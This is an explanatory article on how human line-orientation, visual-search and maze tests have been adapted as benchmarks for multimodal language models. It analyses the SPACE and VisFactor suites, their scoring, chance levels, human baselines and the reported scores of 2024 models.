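# Line orientation, visual search and maze tests as benchmarks for multimodal language models

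## The human tests and what a multimodal model is given

Psychologists have long used line-orientation, visual-search and maze tests to study how people perceive space and act in it. In these simple visual tasks, a person matches the angles of lines, looks for a target among distractors, or finds the way through a maze. Since 2024, researchers have used versions of these tests as benchmarks for multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. The tests suit this purpose because they require almost no knowledge of the world, a computer can draw unlimited new items, and decades of human data exist for comparison.

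However, the interpretation of the human data was developed for people. Psychologists distinguish the task (pick the two lines with matching slopes) from the construct, the ability they want to measure (perception of orientation). Inferring that ability from task performance requires assumptions about the test-taker, such as that the person looks at the whole page or tries to be quick. Some of these assumptions have no counterpart in a model.

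### Judging the angle of a line

Arthur Benton, a neuropsychologist at the University of Iowa, published the Judgment of Line Orientation test with two colleagues in 1978. Each item shows two short line segments above a semicircular fan of 11 numbered lines spaced 18 degrees apart, and the person names or points to the two lines with the same slopes as the segments. *Spatial Orientation Assessment in the Elderly* (Tragantzopoulou and Giannouli, 2024) reports that each segment reproduces a third of a full line, either the part nearest the centre of the fan, the middle or the outer end. The examiner corrects mistakes on five practice items, then gives 30 test items, roughly from easy to hard, without feedback or a time limit.

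An item scores a point only if both lines are right, so guessing adds almost nothing to a score. A person who picks two different numbers at random has a 1 in 55 chance of choosing the correct pair, which comes to about half a point over the whole test. Partial skill also counts for less, since someone who identifies each line correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other, gets only 64% of the items right.

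Benton wanted the test to be "as pure a measure of one aspect of spatial thinking" as anyone could conceive, according to a later essay quoted in *Developing a Short Form of Benton's Judgment of Line Orientation Test* (Calamia, Markon and colleagues, 2011). The person draws nothing, hardly moves and is not scored on speed, so a low score is hard to attribute to clumsiness or slow thinking. Clinicians adjust the total for age and gender and place it in a band from normal to severely impaired. Shorter versions have their own cut-offs. *Altered central vestibular processing in Parkinson's disease with Pisa syndrome*, a study of patients whose trunk leans to one side, uses a 15-item version on which a score below 8 counts as pathological and a score of 8 or 9 as a mild deficit.

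*Neuroanatomical correlates of the Benton Facial Recognition Test*, by Tranel, Vianna and colleagues, linked low scores to damage at the back of the right hemisphere, in line with earlier work. This is part of the case that the test measures spatial perception, because neurologists associate that region with spatial perception on other grounds.

The inference still requires a person who attends equally to both halves of the page, and many patients do not. After a stroke on one side of the brain, people often favour that side of space; in the severe form, called neglect, they ignore the other side. Treccani and Cubelli, in *Spatial Asymmetries Undermine Also the Short Forms*, point out that the easier lines in Benton's items are on the left. They tested 20 patients with left-hemisphere damage and 10 with right-hemisphere damage, none with clinical signs of neglect, on the original items and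 on mirror images of them. Averaged over the full test and eight short forms, the left-damaged patients got 66% of the original items right and the right-damaged patients 60%. On the mirror images the figures were 66% and 69%. In earlier work the same two researchers had found that the gap between the groups disappeared when original and mirrored items were combined, and they call the special weakness of right-damaged patients an artefact of the layout. One group had only ten patients, so the question remains open, but if they are right, some of the anatomical evidence reflects where Benton put the easy lines.

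In the same data, the patients answered 77% of the first ten items correctly and 57% of the last twenty. The difficulty of a line orientation test depends on the particular lines used, so norms for Benton's booklet do not carry over to a computer-drawn imitation with new items.

### Finding a target among distractors

In a visual search experiment, a person looks at a display and reports whether it contains a target. The set size is the number of items in the display, including the target. Treisman and Gelade (1980) compared two kinds of search in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*. In feature search, the target differs from every distractor in one property, such as colour. In conjunction search, only a combination of properties distinguishes the target. For example, a green T among brown Ts and green Xs shares its shape with half the distractors and its colour with the other half.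 Wolfe (2025), in *Visual Search*, credits Treisman and Gelade's work with crystallising many of the field's core concepts.

Treisman and Gelade proposed that the visual system registers simple features everywhere at once, but that joining a colour and a shape into one object takes focused attention, which can be in only one place at a time. If so, adding distractors should hardly slow feature search, but each additional item should make conjunction search take longer.

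Treisman and Gelade's first experiment used cards lettered with stencils and coloured inks. Each card held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters in an area of constant size, and half of the cards contained a target. Six people looked at a fixation spot for a second, saw the card, and pressed one key for "present" or another for "absent" as fast as they could without making errors. In the conjunction condition, the target was a green T. In the feature condition, which used the same distractors, the target was any blue letter or any S, so people had to watch for both colour and shape without combining them. Treisman and Gelade then fitted a straight line to reaction time as a function of set size. The line's slope, in milliseconds per item, is the search slope. Its intercept is the time that does not depend on the number of items, such as the time taken to press the key.

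| Search | Target | Slope (ms per item) | Intercept (ms) | Fitted time at 30 items (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | present | 3.1 | 448 | 541 |
| Feature | absent | 25.1 | 514 | 1,267 |
| Conjunction | present | 28.7 | 398 | 1,259 |
| Conjunction | absent | 67.1 | 397 | 2,410 |

A serial search would explain why the two conjunction slopes differ. Suppose a person checks items one by one, takes *c* milliseconds on each and stops on finding the target. With *N* items and no target, the person checks all *N*, which takes *cN* milliseconds. With a target in a random place, the person checks (*N* + 1)/2 items on average, which takes *c*(*N* + 1)/2 milliseconds. The slope is then *c* when the target is absent and *c*/2 when it is present. The observed ratio of the present slope to the absent slope was 0.43, close enough to a half for Treisman and Gelade to infer a serial search at about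 60 milliseconds per item.

A positive slope alone would not have justified that conclusion. In another of their experiments, people looked for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. This search was slower on average than the conjunction search, taking up to three seconds, but the time did not rise in a straight line with set size. The likely explanation is that people had to move their eyes around the display to see the sizes well but checked several ellipses at each stop. A search can therefore be difficult without involving item-by-item checking, and telling the two apart required both the shape of the whole curve and the ratio between the slopes.

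Even the full pattern has rival explanations. Pashler (1987) found that the present and absent slopes were nearly equal for small displays, and proposed that people search one clump of items at a time, processing the items within each clump in parallel. Wolfe lists as open questions whether serial or parallel models are right and how people decide to stop looking for an absent target. The two-to-one ratio also varies. In a large public data set that Wick (2026) uses as a benchmark in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, conjunction search took 9.2 milliseconds per item with a target and 25.7 without, a ratio of about 2.8. The ordering has held up, with hard searches taking more time per item when the target is absent, and so has the contrast between a flat slope for an obvious target and a steep one for a T among Ls.

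The slope is meaningful only if people take the time they need to answer accurately, rather than guessing or giving up early. In Wick's benchmark data, the display stayed on screen until the person answered and accuracy was near 98% throughout, so difficulty showed up in response times. Treisman and Gelade dropped two volunteers from their second experiment because both missed more than 30% of the targets in large displays of hard-to-distinguish letters.

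Clinicians use a different kind of search, the cancellation task, in which a patient marks every target on a sheet. *Is Two Better than One?* describes the bells test, in which the patient circles 35 small bells among 280 other black silhouettes on an A4 page, with no time limit. The star cancellation sheet in *Resting-state electroencephalography changes in poststroke patients with visuospatial neglect* has 56 small stars among 52 large stars, 10 short words and 13 letters. The score is the number or share of targets the patient misses.

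In a cancellation test, the psychologist looks at where the omissions are. For a letter version with 104 targets, *Bisecting or Not Bisecting*, a study of how to diagnose neglect, sets the cut-off at a difference of four omissions between the left and right halves of the sheet. Healthy people miss at most four letters in total, with a difference of at most two between the sides, and they make no errors on a simpler sheet of 21 lines. A cancellation score is therefore close to useless for ranking healthy adults. It identifies people whose attention fails on one side, provided they can see the marks, hold a pen and understand that they should find all the targets.

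### Tracing a way through a maze

Stanley Porteus, an Australian psychologist, introduced his maze test in 1914 as a supplement to the intelligence tests of the time, which relied heavily on language. It consists of printed mazes of increasing difficulty, arranged by age level. The person draws a pencil line from start to exit without a time limit. A person who enters a blind alley fails that attempt and gets a fresh copy, up to a fixed number of trials. The main score is a "test age" that depends on which mazes the person solved and how many attempts they took. Porteus later added a second score for the quality of the drawing, which counts cut corners, crossed walls and pencil lifts.

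Porteus believed the test measured planning and foresight. Because a single wrong turn ends the attempt, a person who looks ahead before moving the pencil does better than one who tries out each opening. Some later versions are timed. Older editions of the Wechsler intelligence scale for children had a timed maze subtest that also deducted points for errors. The Neuropsychological Assessment Battery, an American clinical kit, places its timed mazes among the tests of executive function, the psychologists' term for planning, self-control and switching attention. Tragantzopoulou and Giannouli's review of spatial orientation tests for older people includes a maze in immersive virtual reality, and they argue that paper-and-pencil tests in general measure everyday wayfinding poorly.

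Mazes are classed as tests of planning, executive function and spatial orientation, and this overlap is their main weakness as a measure. To solve one, a person has to make out the walls, work out which corridors connect, keep a route in mind, resist tempting openings and steer a pencil. A failure alone doesn't show which of these went wrong, but an examiner who watches can often tell. A line that runs through a wall suggests poor eyesight, a tremor or carelessness, while a quick, neat line into a dead end suggests a failure to look ahead. Without an observer or some record of the path, the only result is a pass or a fail.

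The Money Road-Map Test, another route test in the same review, removes some of the ambiguity. The examiner traces a winding path with 32 turns on a city map, and the person says "left" or "right" at each corner without rotating the sheet. Because the route is given and the answers are spoken, the test requires no planning or drawing. The person still has to imagine facing the direction of travel, and each of the 32 answers is right or wrong independently of the rest.

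### How an image reaches a language model

A multimodal model receives the same picture as a grid of pixels, which software rescales to a standard size or cuts into tiles of that size. The image encoder, which turns pictures into vectors (lists of numbers), then divides the image into square patches. In the vision transformer, a design from Google researchers that many encoders follow, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch holds 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies these by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, adds information about the patch's position, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers that update each vector using information from the others.

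In a common arrangement, a small connecting network converts the results into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for pieces of words. These vectors are the language model's only access to the picture. It receives them in sequence with the written question and produces its answer one piece of text at a time.

Images can lose detail during processing. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, scales an image to 896 by 896 pixels and condenses it to 256 vectors, so each represents an area of 56 by 56 pixels on average. How much this matters depends on the size of the drawing. Neighbouring lines in Benton's array differ by 18 degrees. Turning a 50-pixel line by that angle moves its free end about 16 pixels, the width of one patch in the example above. A longer line makes the same angle easier to recover. When a model picks the neighbouring line, the cause may be poor judgement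 of orientation or a drawing that is too small, and only a version of the test with larger drawings can separate the two.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) stress another difference in *Human-Like Attention?*, a comparison of visual search in people and models. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so people move their eyes to focus on one region after another. Most current models encode the whole image at one resolution in a single pass. The language model can reuse the resulting vectors as it writes its answer, but it cannot get a sharper view of one corner. The transformer's "attention" does not provide that view either, because it only mixes information between vectors. The architectural studies that Zhang and colleagues cite warn against equating it with a person's deliberate focus. Some systems let a model crop and enlarge parts of the picture, which is roughly equivalent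 to moving its eyes. Zhang and colleagues excluded such tools because they wanted to measure what the model does unaided.

Reaction time is also missing. For an image of fixed size and a one-word answer, the model performs the same amount of computation whether the display contains 4 letters or 32. The delay that a user notices depends mostly on the hardware, the queue and the length of the reply. Experimenters therefore have to look for the search slope in errors or, as Wick proposes, in the number of reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that a model produces before it answers. The model also can't trace a path with a pencil. It can write a list of moves, give coordinates or produce code that draws a line, but each of these requires it to translate the path into symbols, which a child solving a Porteus maze doesn't have to do.

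### Turning a human test into a prompt

Anyone who adapts one of these tests has to decide which images and instructions to give the model, how it should answer, how to score the answer and whom to compare it with. Each decision can change what the result measures.

Copying the published items would allow comparison with human norms, but old test material may have been in the model's training data, and a clinical booklet offers only 30 items. Most researchers generate their own items, which lets them control set size, line length or the number of turns but means they can't use the norms. They also choose how to present each item. A maze, for example, can be a picture or an array of characters in which one symbol stands for a wall and another for open floor. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPACE, a suite that contains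 versions of all three human tests in both presentations. The text array doesn't require the model to process an image, so a large performance gap between the two presentations suggests that vision is the bottleneck, as long as their contents match.

Human examiners help people understand the task before scoring begins. In *Standardization in the judgment of line orientation test in elderly people*, a study from north-eastern Brazil, the examiner points at the two target lines while explaining the task. Benton's procedure adds five practice items with corrections. The examiner can then be fairly sure that a wrong answer is not due to a misunderstanding. A model usually gets a few sentences of instruction and no practice, so a low score may reflect the wording of the prompt. Rewording the prompt or adding worked examples is the closest available way to check for this.

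The answer format fixes the chance level, the score that random answers would earn on average. Benton's free choice of two lines from 11 puts it below 2%. The same item with four ready-made options has a chance level of 25%, and a yes-or-no search has one of 50%. Raw percentages from different formats are thus not comparable. A usual remedy is to rescale accuracy as

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

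which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.47 on a four-option test but only 0.20 on a yes-or-no test. Options also change the task. With four candidate pairs of lines in view, a model can rule out three by rough comparison and never estimate an angle, whereas a person with Benton's booklet has to locate both lines in the full array.

The scoring method determines which kinds of error can be told apart. In a search experiment with equal numbers of target-present and target-absent displays, a model that always answers "absent" scores 50%, and one that guesses at random scores about the same. Reporting misses and false alarms separately distinguishes the two. For mazes, scoring only the complete route is strict and easy to interpret. Giving credit for each correct move preserves some of the detail that Porteus's examiner could see on the page, but it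 also rewards a path that starts correctly and then runs into a wall.

A human baseline is the score of people on the same items, and interpreting it requires knowing the conditions under which they took the test. Treisman and Gelade's six participants were between 24 and 29 years old, came from a university panel, and did at least 768 trials each in their first experiment. Three of them had been in a similar experiment before. Zhang and colleagues recruited 1,250 people online, with a mean age of 44, and paid each £2.10 for a session of about 14 minutes. These participants did nine practice trials and then 126 scored ones, mostly on laptops, and learned after each answer whether it was correct. The models in the same study got a short written instruction and no feedback. Both groups are reasonable samples of human search, but the first had far more practice, and whether a model does better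 or worse than people may depend on which group it is compared with.

Clinical norms are even less useful for interpreting a model's score. A patient who scores 7 on the 15-item line test falls in the pathological range, and a neurologist has reason to suspect damage to particular parts of the brain because other patients with such scores had it. For a model, the same score means only that it got eight items wrong. To find out whether the errors began in the image encoder, the language model or the reading of the instructions, a researcher has to vary the items and the presentation and see which change removes the errors.

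## SPACE: line angles, target grids and mazes in one suite

Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Apple released SPACE (Spatial Perception And Cognition Evaluation) in October 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They define spatial cognition as the ability to perceive one's surroundings, build a mental representation of them, and use it to navigate and handle objects. They wanted to know whether this ability emerges in models that learn from text, images and video without having a body, and concluded that it had not yet emerged in the models of 2024.

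### Fifteen tasks under one protocol

Five of the 15 tasks concern whole environments. The model receives a video of a walk through a simulated building with paintings on the walls, or a map version of the walk. Depending on the task, it then estimates the direction of a landmark, estimates distances, picks the correct sketch map, retraces the route or finds a shortcut.

The other ten tasks adapt tests that people take at a desk. In four of them, the model has to rotate a shape mentally, imagine a scene from another position, fit together the pieces of a cut-up square, or predict the water level in a tilted container. In three memory tasks, it repeats a sequence of taps on blocks, adds two grids of dots, or searches boxes for hidden treasures. The remaining three are line orientation, selective attention (a search task) and maze completion.

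Eleven tasks are multiple-choice with four options each. Four more, including the mazes, are interactive. All prompts are zero-shot, meaning they contain instructions but no worked examples. The instructions are to think step by step and answer in a fixed format.

Models sometimes favour an option because of its position in the list, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues ask every multiple-choice question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. A model that always picks option 2 then scores exactly 25%. The published score is the mean of the four runs, and the "±" figure beside it is the standard deviation across them. That figure measures only how much the score changes when the options are reordered. A different set of items could also change the score, which matters for line orientation because that test has only 50 items. A score near 40% on 50 items has a standard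 error of up to 7 percentage points, depending on how far the four runs agree on each item.

With four options, random guessing also scores 25% on average. VisFactor, a suite introduced in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), uses other formats that lower the chance level to 2.9%.

The human baseline comes from 29 people aged 20 to 50. They saw the questions as web pages, with the same wording as the model prompts and no further explanation, and typed their answers into a file. They were told not to use pen and paper, and each spent an estimated 60 to 90 minutes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the questions among the participants and scored all the answers together. SPACE has about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, counting image and text versions separately, so each person answered around 70, including only one or two line items with pictures. The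 baseline therefore pools first attempts by people without practice. It is a reasonable match for a zero-shot prompt but can't be compared with Benton's norms, which come from people who had practised with corrections.

SPACE has no human baseline for its interactive tasks because testing people on them would have required meeting the participants in person, which the Apple team was not equipped to do.

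Every task except the water level test also has a text version. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that the text versions of line orientation, mental rotation and the cut-up square are substantially easier than the image versions. They regard the two versions of each other task as closely matched.

### The angle between two lines

Each line orientation item shows two lines in one picture and a legend of 11 numbered reference lines in another. The two lines are random except that the angle between them is a multiple of 18 degrees, from 0 to 180. The model has to choose the pair of reference lines that form the same angle.

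The options in the paper's sample prompt are lines 1 and 9, 1 and 7, 1 and 10, and 1 and 3. If neighbouring reference lines are 18 degrees apart, as in Benton's fan, the angle between lines *m* and *n* is 18 × |*m* − *n*| degrees, so the options stand for 144, 108, 162 and 36 degrees. If the lines in the picture lie at 36 and 144 degrees on the fan's scale, the angle between them is 108 degrees, and the correct option is lines 1 and 7.

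On Benton's test, the same two lines have a different answer. The line at 36 degrees is parallel to reference line 3 and the line at 144 degrees to reference line 9, so the correct answer is "3 and 9". Five pairs of reference lines form an angle of 108 degrees (1 and 7, 2 and 8, 3 and 9, 4 and 10, 5 and 11), but only 3 and 9 have the right slopes, and "1 and 7" would be wrong for both lines. If the whole picture turns by 18 degrees, Benton's answer changes to 4 and 10, while the SPACE answer stays the same. A solver that misjudges both lines by 18 degrees in the same direction therefore gets the SPACE item right but would get Benton's item wrong.

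This change may not have been deliberate, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues also describe Benton's original as a search for two reference lines with the same angle between them. SPACE measures how well a model estimates the angle between two lines, whereas Benton wanted to measure how well people perceive each line's orientation.

How precisely a solver must estimate an angle depends on the answer options. To tell 144 from 162 degrees, it must be accurate to within about 9 degrees. To recognise 36 degrees in the sample, it only has to see that the angle is acute, since the other three options are obtuse. A solver that can only tell acute from obtuse angles, and otherwise guesses, would always be right when the answer is 36 degrees and right a third of the time when it isn't. If all four answers are equally likely, it would score 50% on this set of options, twice the chance level.

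The question is also ambiguous, because two straight lines, extended until they cross, form two angles that add up to 180 degrees. In the sample, 144 degrees (lines 1 and 9) and 36 degrees (lines 1 and 3) are such a pair. Unless the drawing shows which ends of the two lines belong together, a solver can measure correctly and still choose the wrong option. If the three wrong options are chosen at random from the ten other possible angles, the second angle is among them in 30% of the items, not counting right angles, where the two are equal. This ambiguity may explain some of the mistakes people made on this task.

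The text version is a different task because a model can solve it without a visual impression of an angle. The model receives an array of zeros, with no legend, in which 1s form one line and 2s form the other. It then chooses which of four similar arrays has the matching angle. In the sample, the 1s and 2s lie in the same row, separated by a gap, so a model can establish that the lines are parallel by comparing row numbers. For sloping lines, it can calculate the slope from the row and column numbers of the ends.

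### Finding the target in a grid

The selective attention task adapts the cancellation tests described above. The model receives a picture of a target and a grid of icons, and chooses the option that lists the positions of all the targets as (row, column) pairs, counted from zero at the top left corner. In the sample prompt, the target is a picture of an apple, and every icon in the grid is also an apple, but only some match the target. The 100 items use grids from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6. The image gets larger with the grid, so each cell stays between about 170 and 205 pixels wide before any rescaling by the model.

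The paper's letter version of the task has a 5 × 5 sample in which the target is the letter "e". Each option places one target in every row, so the four options can be written as column numbers:

| Option | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A solver needs to read only two of the 25 cells. An "e" at row 0, column 3 rules out options 3 and 4. An "e" at row 4, column 3 then rules out option 2. These two cells are enough whichever option is correct, because each option implies a different combination of "e" and "not e" in them.

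Other items may need a third cell, but never more. Any two options differ in at least one cell, and reading that cell eliminates at least one of them, so three readings are enough to narrow four options to one. The limit is the same for a 3 × 3 grid and a 6 × 6 grid. A patient with a cancellation sheet, by contrast, has to search the whole page and decide when to stop.

In this sample, a solver can even find the answer without the grid. Taking the most common column in each row of the table gives 3, 1, 4, 1 and 3, which is option 1. This works because options 2 and 4 each differ from the correct answer in only one position, so the correct answer most resembles the others. The 25% chance level assumes random guessing and doesn't account for such clues. Researchers usually measure their effect by running the test without the grid.

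The 2024 models can't have relied on this trick much. The options have the same form in the image and letter versions, but OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70.2% with images and 98.8% with letters. Three smaller open-weight models scored between 32% and 44% with images.

A model that uses the options efficiently only has to find a cell from its row and column numbers and decide whether the icon in it matches the target. Both are visual skills, but neither is search as studied in the human experiments. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also report a single accuracy for all grid sizes, which gives no search slope, and they don't report omissions on the left and right halves of the grid, the main result of a clinical cancellation test. For newer models, Wick comes closer to the human experiments by recording the effort a model spends as the display grows.

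### One move at a time through a maze

Ramakrishnan and colleagues generated 45 mazes in sizes of 11 × 11, 23 × 23 and 31 × 31 cells. At each turn, the model receives a new picture of the whole maze, with blue walls, black open floor, a yellow square at the current position and a red circle at the goal. It replies with one action: up, down, left, right or stop. The attempt ends when the model chooses "stop" or has used 250 actions, and it succeeds only if the model stops at the goal.

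One sample in the paper is the text version of a 23 × 23 maze, with the start at row 1, column 1 and the goal at row 21, column 19. The walls force the first four moves, which are down twice and right twice. The path then forks up and down at row 3, column 3, and nothing near the fork shows which branch leads to the goal. The goal is 20 rows below the start and 18 columns across, so reaching it takes at least 38 moves, plus a stop.

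Within a single attempt at a Porteus maze, every mistake is final. Under that rule, a model that chose the right action 96% of the time would complete 39 actions in a row in about one attempt out of five, since 0.96³⁹ ≈ 0.20. In SPACE, a model can walk back out of a blind alley, and the limit of 250 actions leaves up to 211 to spare in this maze, so a failure takes more than an occasional mistake. The success rate doesn't show whether a model that failed went back and forth between two cells, kept walking into walls, stopped too early, or reached the goal without stopping.

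The chance level of 0% mostly reflects the "stop" action, so it is a poor measure of how difficult the mazes are. A random player that picks among five actions has an 80% chance of not stopping on any given turn. Its chance of making 38 moves without stopping is 0.8³⁸, or about 1 in 5,000, and almost none of those walks would end at the goal. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe maze scores as near chance, they mean the scores are near zero.

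Picture size could also matter here. The largest mazes are 3,100 pixels wide, with 100 pixels per cell, and the model's developer largely decides how the picture is processed after submission. Gemma 3, which was not part of the study, would shrink each cell to 29 pixels, about half the width of the area that one of its image vectors represents.

The two versions of the maze are less closely matched than the paper suggests. At each turn, the text prompt gives the row and column of the current position and of the goal. The image prompt gives no coordinates, so the model must work out both positions from the picture. However, only the image prompt mentions a status message that may appear after a collision with a wall. A difference between the two scores therefore combines the effects of reading a picture and of these hints.

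### Scores of people and 2024 models

The two strongest models in the study were GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives their percentage scores on the three tasks.

| Task | Presentation | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line orientation | image | 82.0 | 40.5 | 26.5 | 25 |
| Line orientation | text | 98.0 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 25 |
| Selective attention | image | 95.0 | 90.5 | 70.2 | 25 |
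| Selective attention | text | 96.0 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 25 |
| Maze completion | image | not tested | 2.2 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Maze completion | text | not tested | 10.0 | 21.5 | 0 |

On line orientation from images, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than guessing. GPT-4o and the four other multimodal models scored between 21.0% and 26.5%. After rescaling for chance, Claude's score is 0.21 and the human participants' score is 0.76. A solver who could only tell acute angles from obtuse ones could get 50% on the sample options, which is more than Claude scored.

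Claude scores 30 points lower on the image version of this task than on the text version, and GPT-4o scores 40 points lower. Vision alone can't explain these gaps, because people also scored 16 points higher on the text version. The text items can be solved with arithmetic and have no legend.

The grids are a better comparison, since people did about equally well on the image and letter versions. GPT-4o lost 28.6 points when it had to read the grid from an image, and Claude lost 6.5. The sample letter grids go up to 9 × 9, larger than any of the image grids, so the letter version does not have the advantage of fewer cells. But letters are easier to tell apart than icons, since two pictures of apples may differ only in small details. GPT-4o's loss may therefore come from trouble comparing similar icons, finding the right cell, or both.

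With 45 mazes and three runs, GPT-4o's 10.4% from images corresponds to only 14 solved mazes in 135 attempts, and Claude's 2.2% to three. The paper gives no separate results for the three maze sizes. If the sizes are equally common, GPT-4o could have solved about a third of the smallest mazes and none of the others. Claude solved only 10% of the mazes from text, so it couldn't lose more than 10 points by switching to images. Its drop of 7.8 points therefore doesn't show that it read the mazes well.

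Across the ten desk-based tasks, Claude averaged 43.8% and GPT-4o 40.1% with images. On the text versions, available for nine of the tasks, both averaged about 65%. Scores varied widely between tasks. Claude reproduced 97.5% of the sequences in the text version of the block-tapping test, but scored 21.8% on the image version of perspective taking, where people scored 80%. After a first-person video walk, GPT-4o chose the right direction to a landmark 32% of the time, compared with 83% for people.

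Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models "fall short of the spatial intelligence of animals". The three tasks considered here can't support that comparison, since no animal has taken them. The researchers note that research on such small-scale tests is specific to humans. The claim has to rest on the five tasks about whole environments, which resemble experiments on animal navigation.

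### Control questions about the pictures

Another possible explanation for the low scores is that the models could not make out the pictures. To test this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote six sets of simpler multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of input and gave them to GPT-4o and its predecessor GPT-4v. The table shows some of the results for images, in per cent correct.

| Picture | Question | GPT-4o | GPT-4v |
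|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Which landmarks are visible? | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Map | What is your current location? | 78.2 | 86.2 |
| Map | What is the size of the grid? | 30.4 | 55.8 |
| Scattered objects | Is one object to the left of another? | 89.8 | 78.4 |
| Water containers | By what angle did the container turn? | 38.7 | 32.4 |
| Icon grid | What is the size of the grid? | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| Icon grid | How many icons are there? | 83.0 | 74.5 |
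| Icon grid | How many different icons are there? | 58.2 | 35.8 |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the average on each set of questions is much higher than the score on the corresponding SPACE task. They infer that the models understood the inputs and most likely failed the tasks because they lacked spatial cognition.

The argument is strong for perspective taking. GPT-4o averaged 92.4% on the control questions about scattered objects, so it could evidently identify the objects and tell roughly where they were, but it averaged only 26.5% when it had to imagine standing beside one object and facing another. The argument is similarly strong for the text versions of the maps, where both models answered more than 90% of the control questions correctly but did little better than chance at estimating directions.

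For other tasks, the gap is small. GPT-4o averaged 77.2% on the control questions for icon grids and 70.2% on the task itself, compared with 64.0% and 59.0% for water containers. On the grids, its weakest control result was for counting the different icons, which requires recognising which icons are the same, as does finding the target. On the containers, it was weakest at judging how far the container had turned. It often got this wrong, and predicting the water level depends on it. These results fit poor perception at least as well as they fit poor spatial reasoning.

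None of the control questions used the maze pictures. The maps are the closest substitute, but they show only a small area around the current position, five cells by five in the text version. They also reverse the mazes' colours, using black for obstacles and blue for open floor. GPT-4o named the size of these small grids correctly only 30.4% of the time and misstated its own location in more than a fifth of cases. In a maze, it would have to find its position again at every turn, on a board up to 31 cells wide, and the control results don't show that it could.

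The line figures had no control questions. GPT-4o may have scored 26.5% because it misperceived the lines, misread the legend, measured the other of the two angles, or estimated the angle correctly but failed to convert it into a pair of reference lines. Simple questions, such as whether the two lines are parallel or what the angle is in degrees, would have helped to separate these possibilities. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also check whether the image encoder preserves the angle. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) ran a check of this kind on a later open-weight model and recovered the angle of a line with an average error of about 2 degrees, far less than the 18-degree steps in SPACE.

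The control questions also left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest image scores on both the line figures and the icon grids.

### No published scores for newer models

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published SPACE results for models released in 2025 or 2026. The instructions for running Apple's *SPACE benchmark* list only models from 2024 and earlier, although anyone can download the items and the code. Ecosyste.ms (2025), an index of open-source software, lists the last change to the code as 18 April 2025, two days after its release. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compared GPT-5 and other models of its generation on eight other spatial benchmarks.

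The scores in this section therefore come from models that are now about two years old, and at least the maze results are badly out of date. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a different set of mazes, presented as images with up to three moves per turn. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the exit every time, and GPT-6.1 did so in 99.6% of cases.

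## VisFactor: a 1976 test kit rescored to remove lucky guesses

Jen-tse Huang, Dasen Dai and colleagues introduced VisFactor in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*. They took 20 tests from a kit that psychologists have used since the 1970s and changed the scoring so that random answers earn 2.9% on average, compared with 25% on SPACE's four-option questions. The latest version of their paper, from 2026, covers 39 models.

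### Choosing 20 tests out of 72

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, published the kit in 1976. According to ETS's *Kit of Factor-Referenced Cognitive Tests (1976 Edition)*, it holds 72 short tests that serve as markers for 23 "cognitive factors". A factor is a statistical pattern in which people who do well on one of its tests tend to do well on the others. Researchers can include the same tests in different studies to check whether they have found the same factor.

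In *Manual for Kit of Reference Tests for Cognitive Factors*, the manual for the kit's previous edition, French, Ekstrom and Price (1963) call the factors abilities, but they say they do so only for convenience, because their work gave no reason to accept or reject that interpretation. Huang and colleagues go further and treat the tests as measures of basic visual abilities.

VisFactor excludes three memory-span tests because they require people to write down what they hear, and four other tests because they require drawing. Forty-five of the remaining 65 tests work as text alone. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 82.9% on those, so VisFactor focuses on the 20 that need pictures.

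VisFactor contains no mazes because the maze test, SS1, is one of the four drawing tests. ETS lists SS1 as the Maze Tracing Speed Test, and French and colleagues describe the task as finding and marking an open path through a series of paper mazes. VisFactor does contain two other tests of the same factor, spatial scanning. In Choosing a Path, a person traces tangled lines, as in a circuit diagram, to find the one set that runs from start to finish through a circle. The other is Map Planning, described below.

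A drawing test can sometimes be converted into one that requires no drawing. The Copying Test asks people to copy a four-line figure onto a grid of dots. Huang and colleagues kept it by asking only for the row and column of the last dot. A maze with several exits would have allowed a similar question.

### Patterns, pictures and maps

Three of the 20 tests come closest to the perception, search and route-finding tasks in this field:

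- In Hidden Patterns, the model sees a small line figure and a larger pattern, and decides whether the figure occurs in the pattern at the same size and orientation.
- In Identical Pictures, a person picks the one picture out of five that is the same as a target. VisFactor shows the model the target with one candidate at a time and asks whether the two are exactly the same.
- In Map Planning, the model sees a street map on which circles block some of the streets. It finds the shortest route between two lettered points and gives the number of the only building that the route touches.

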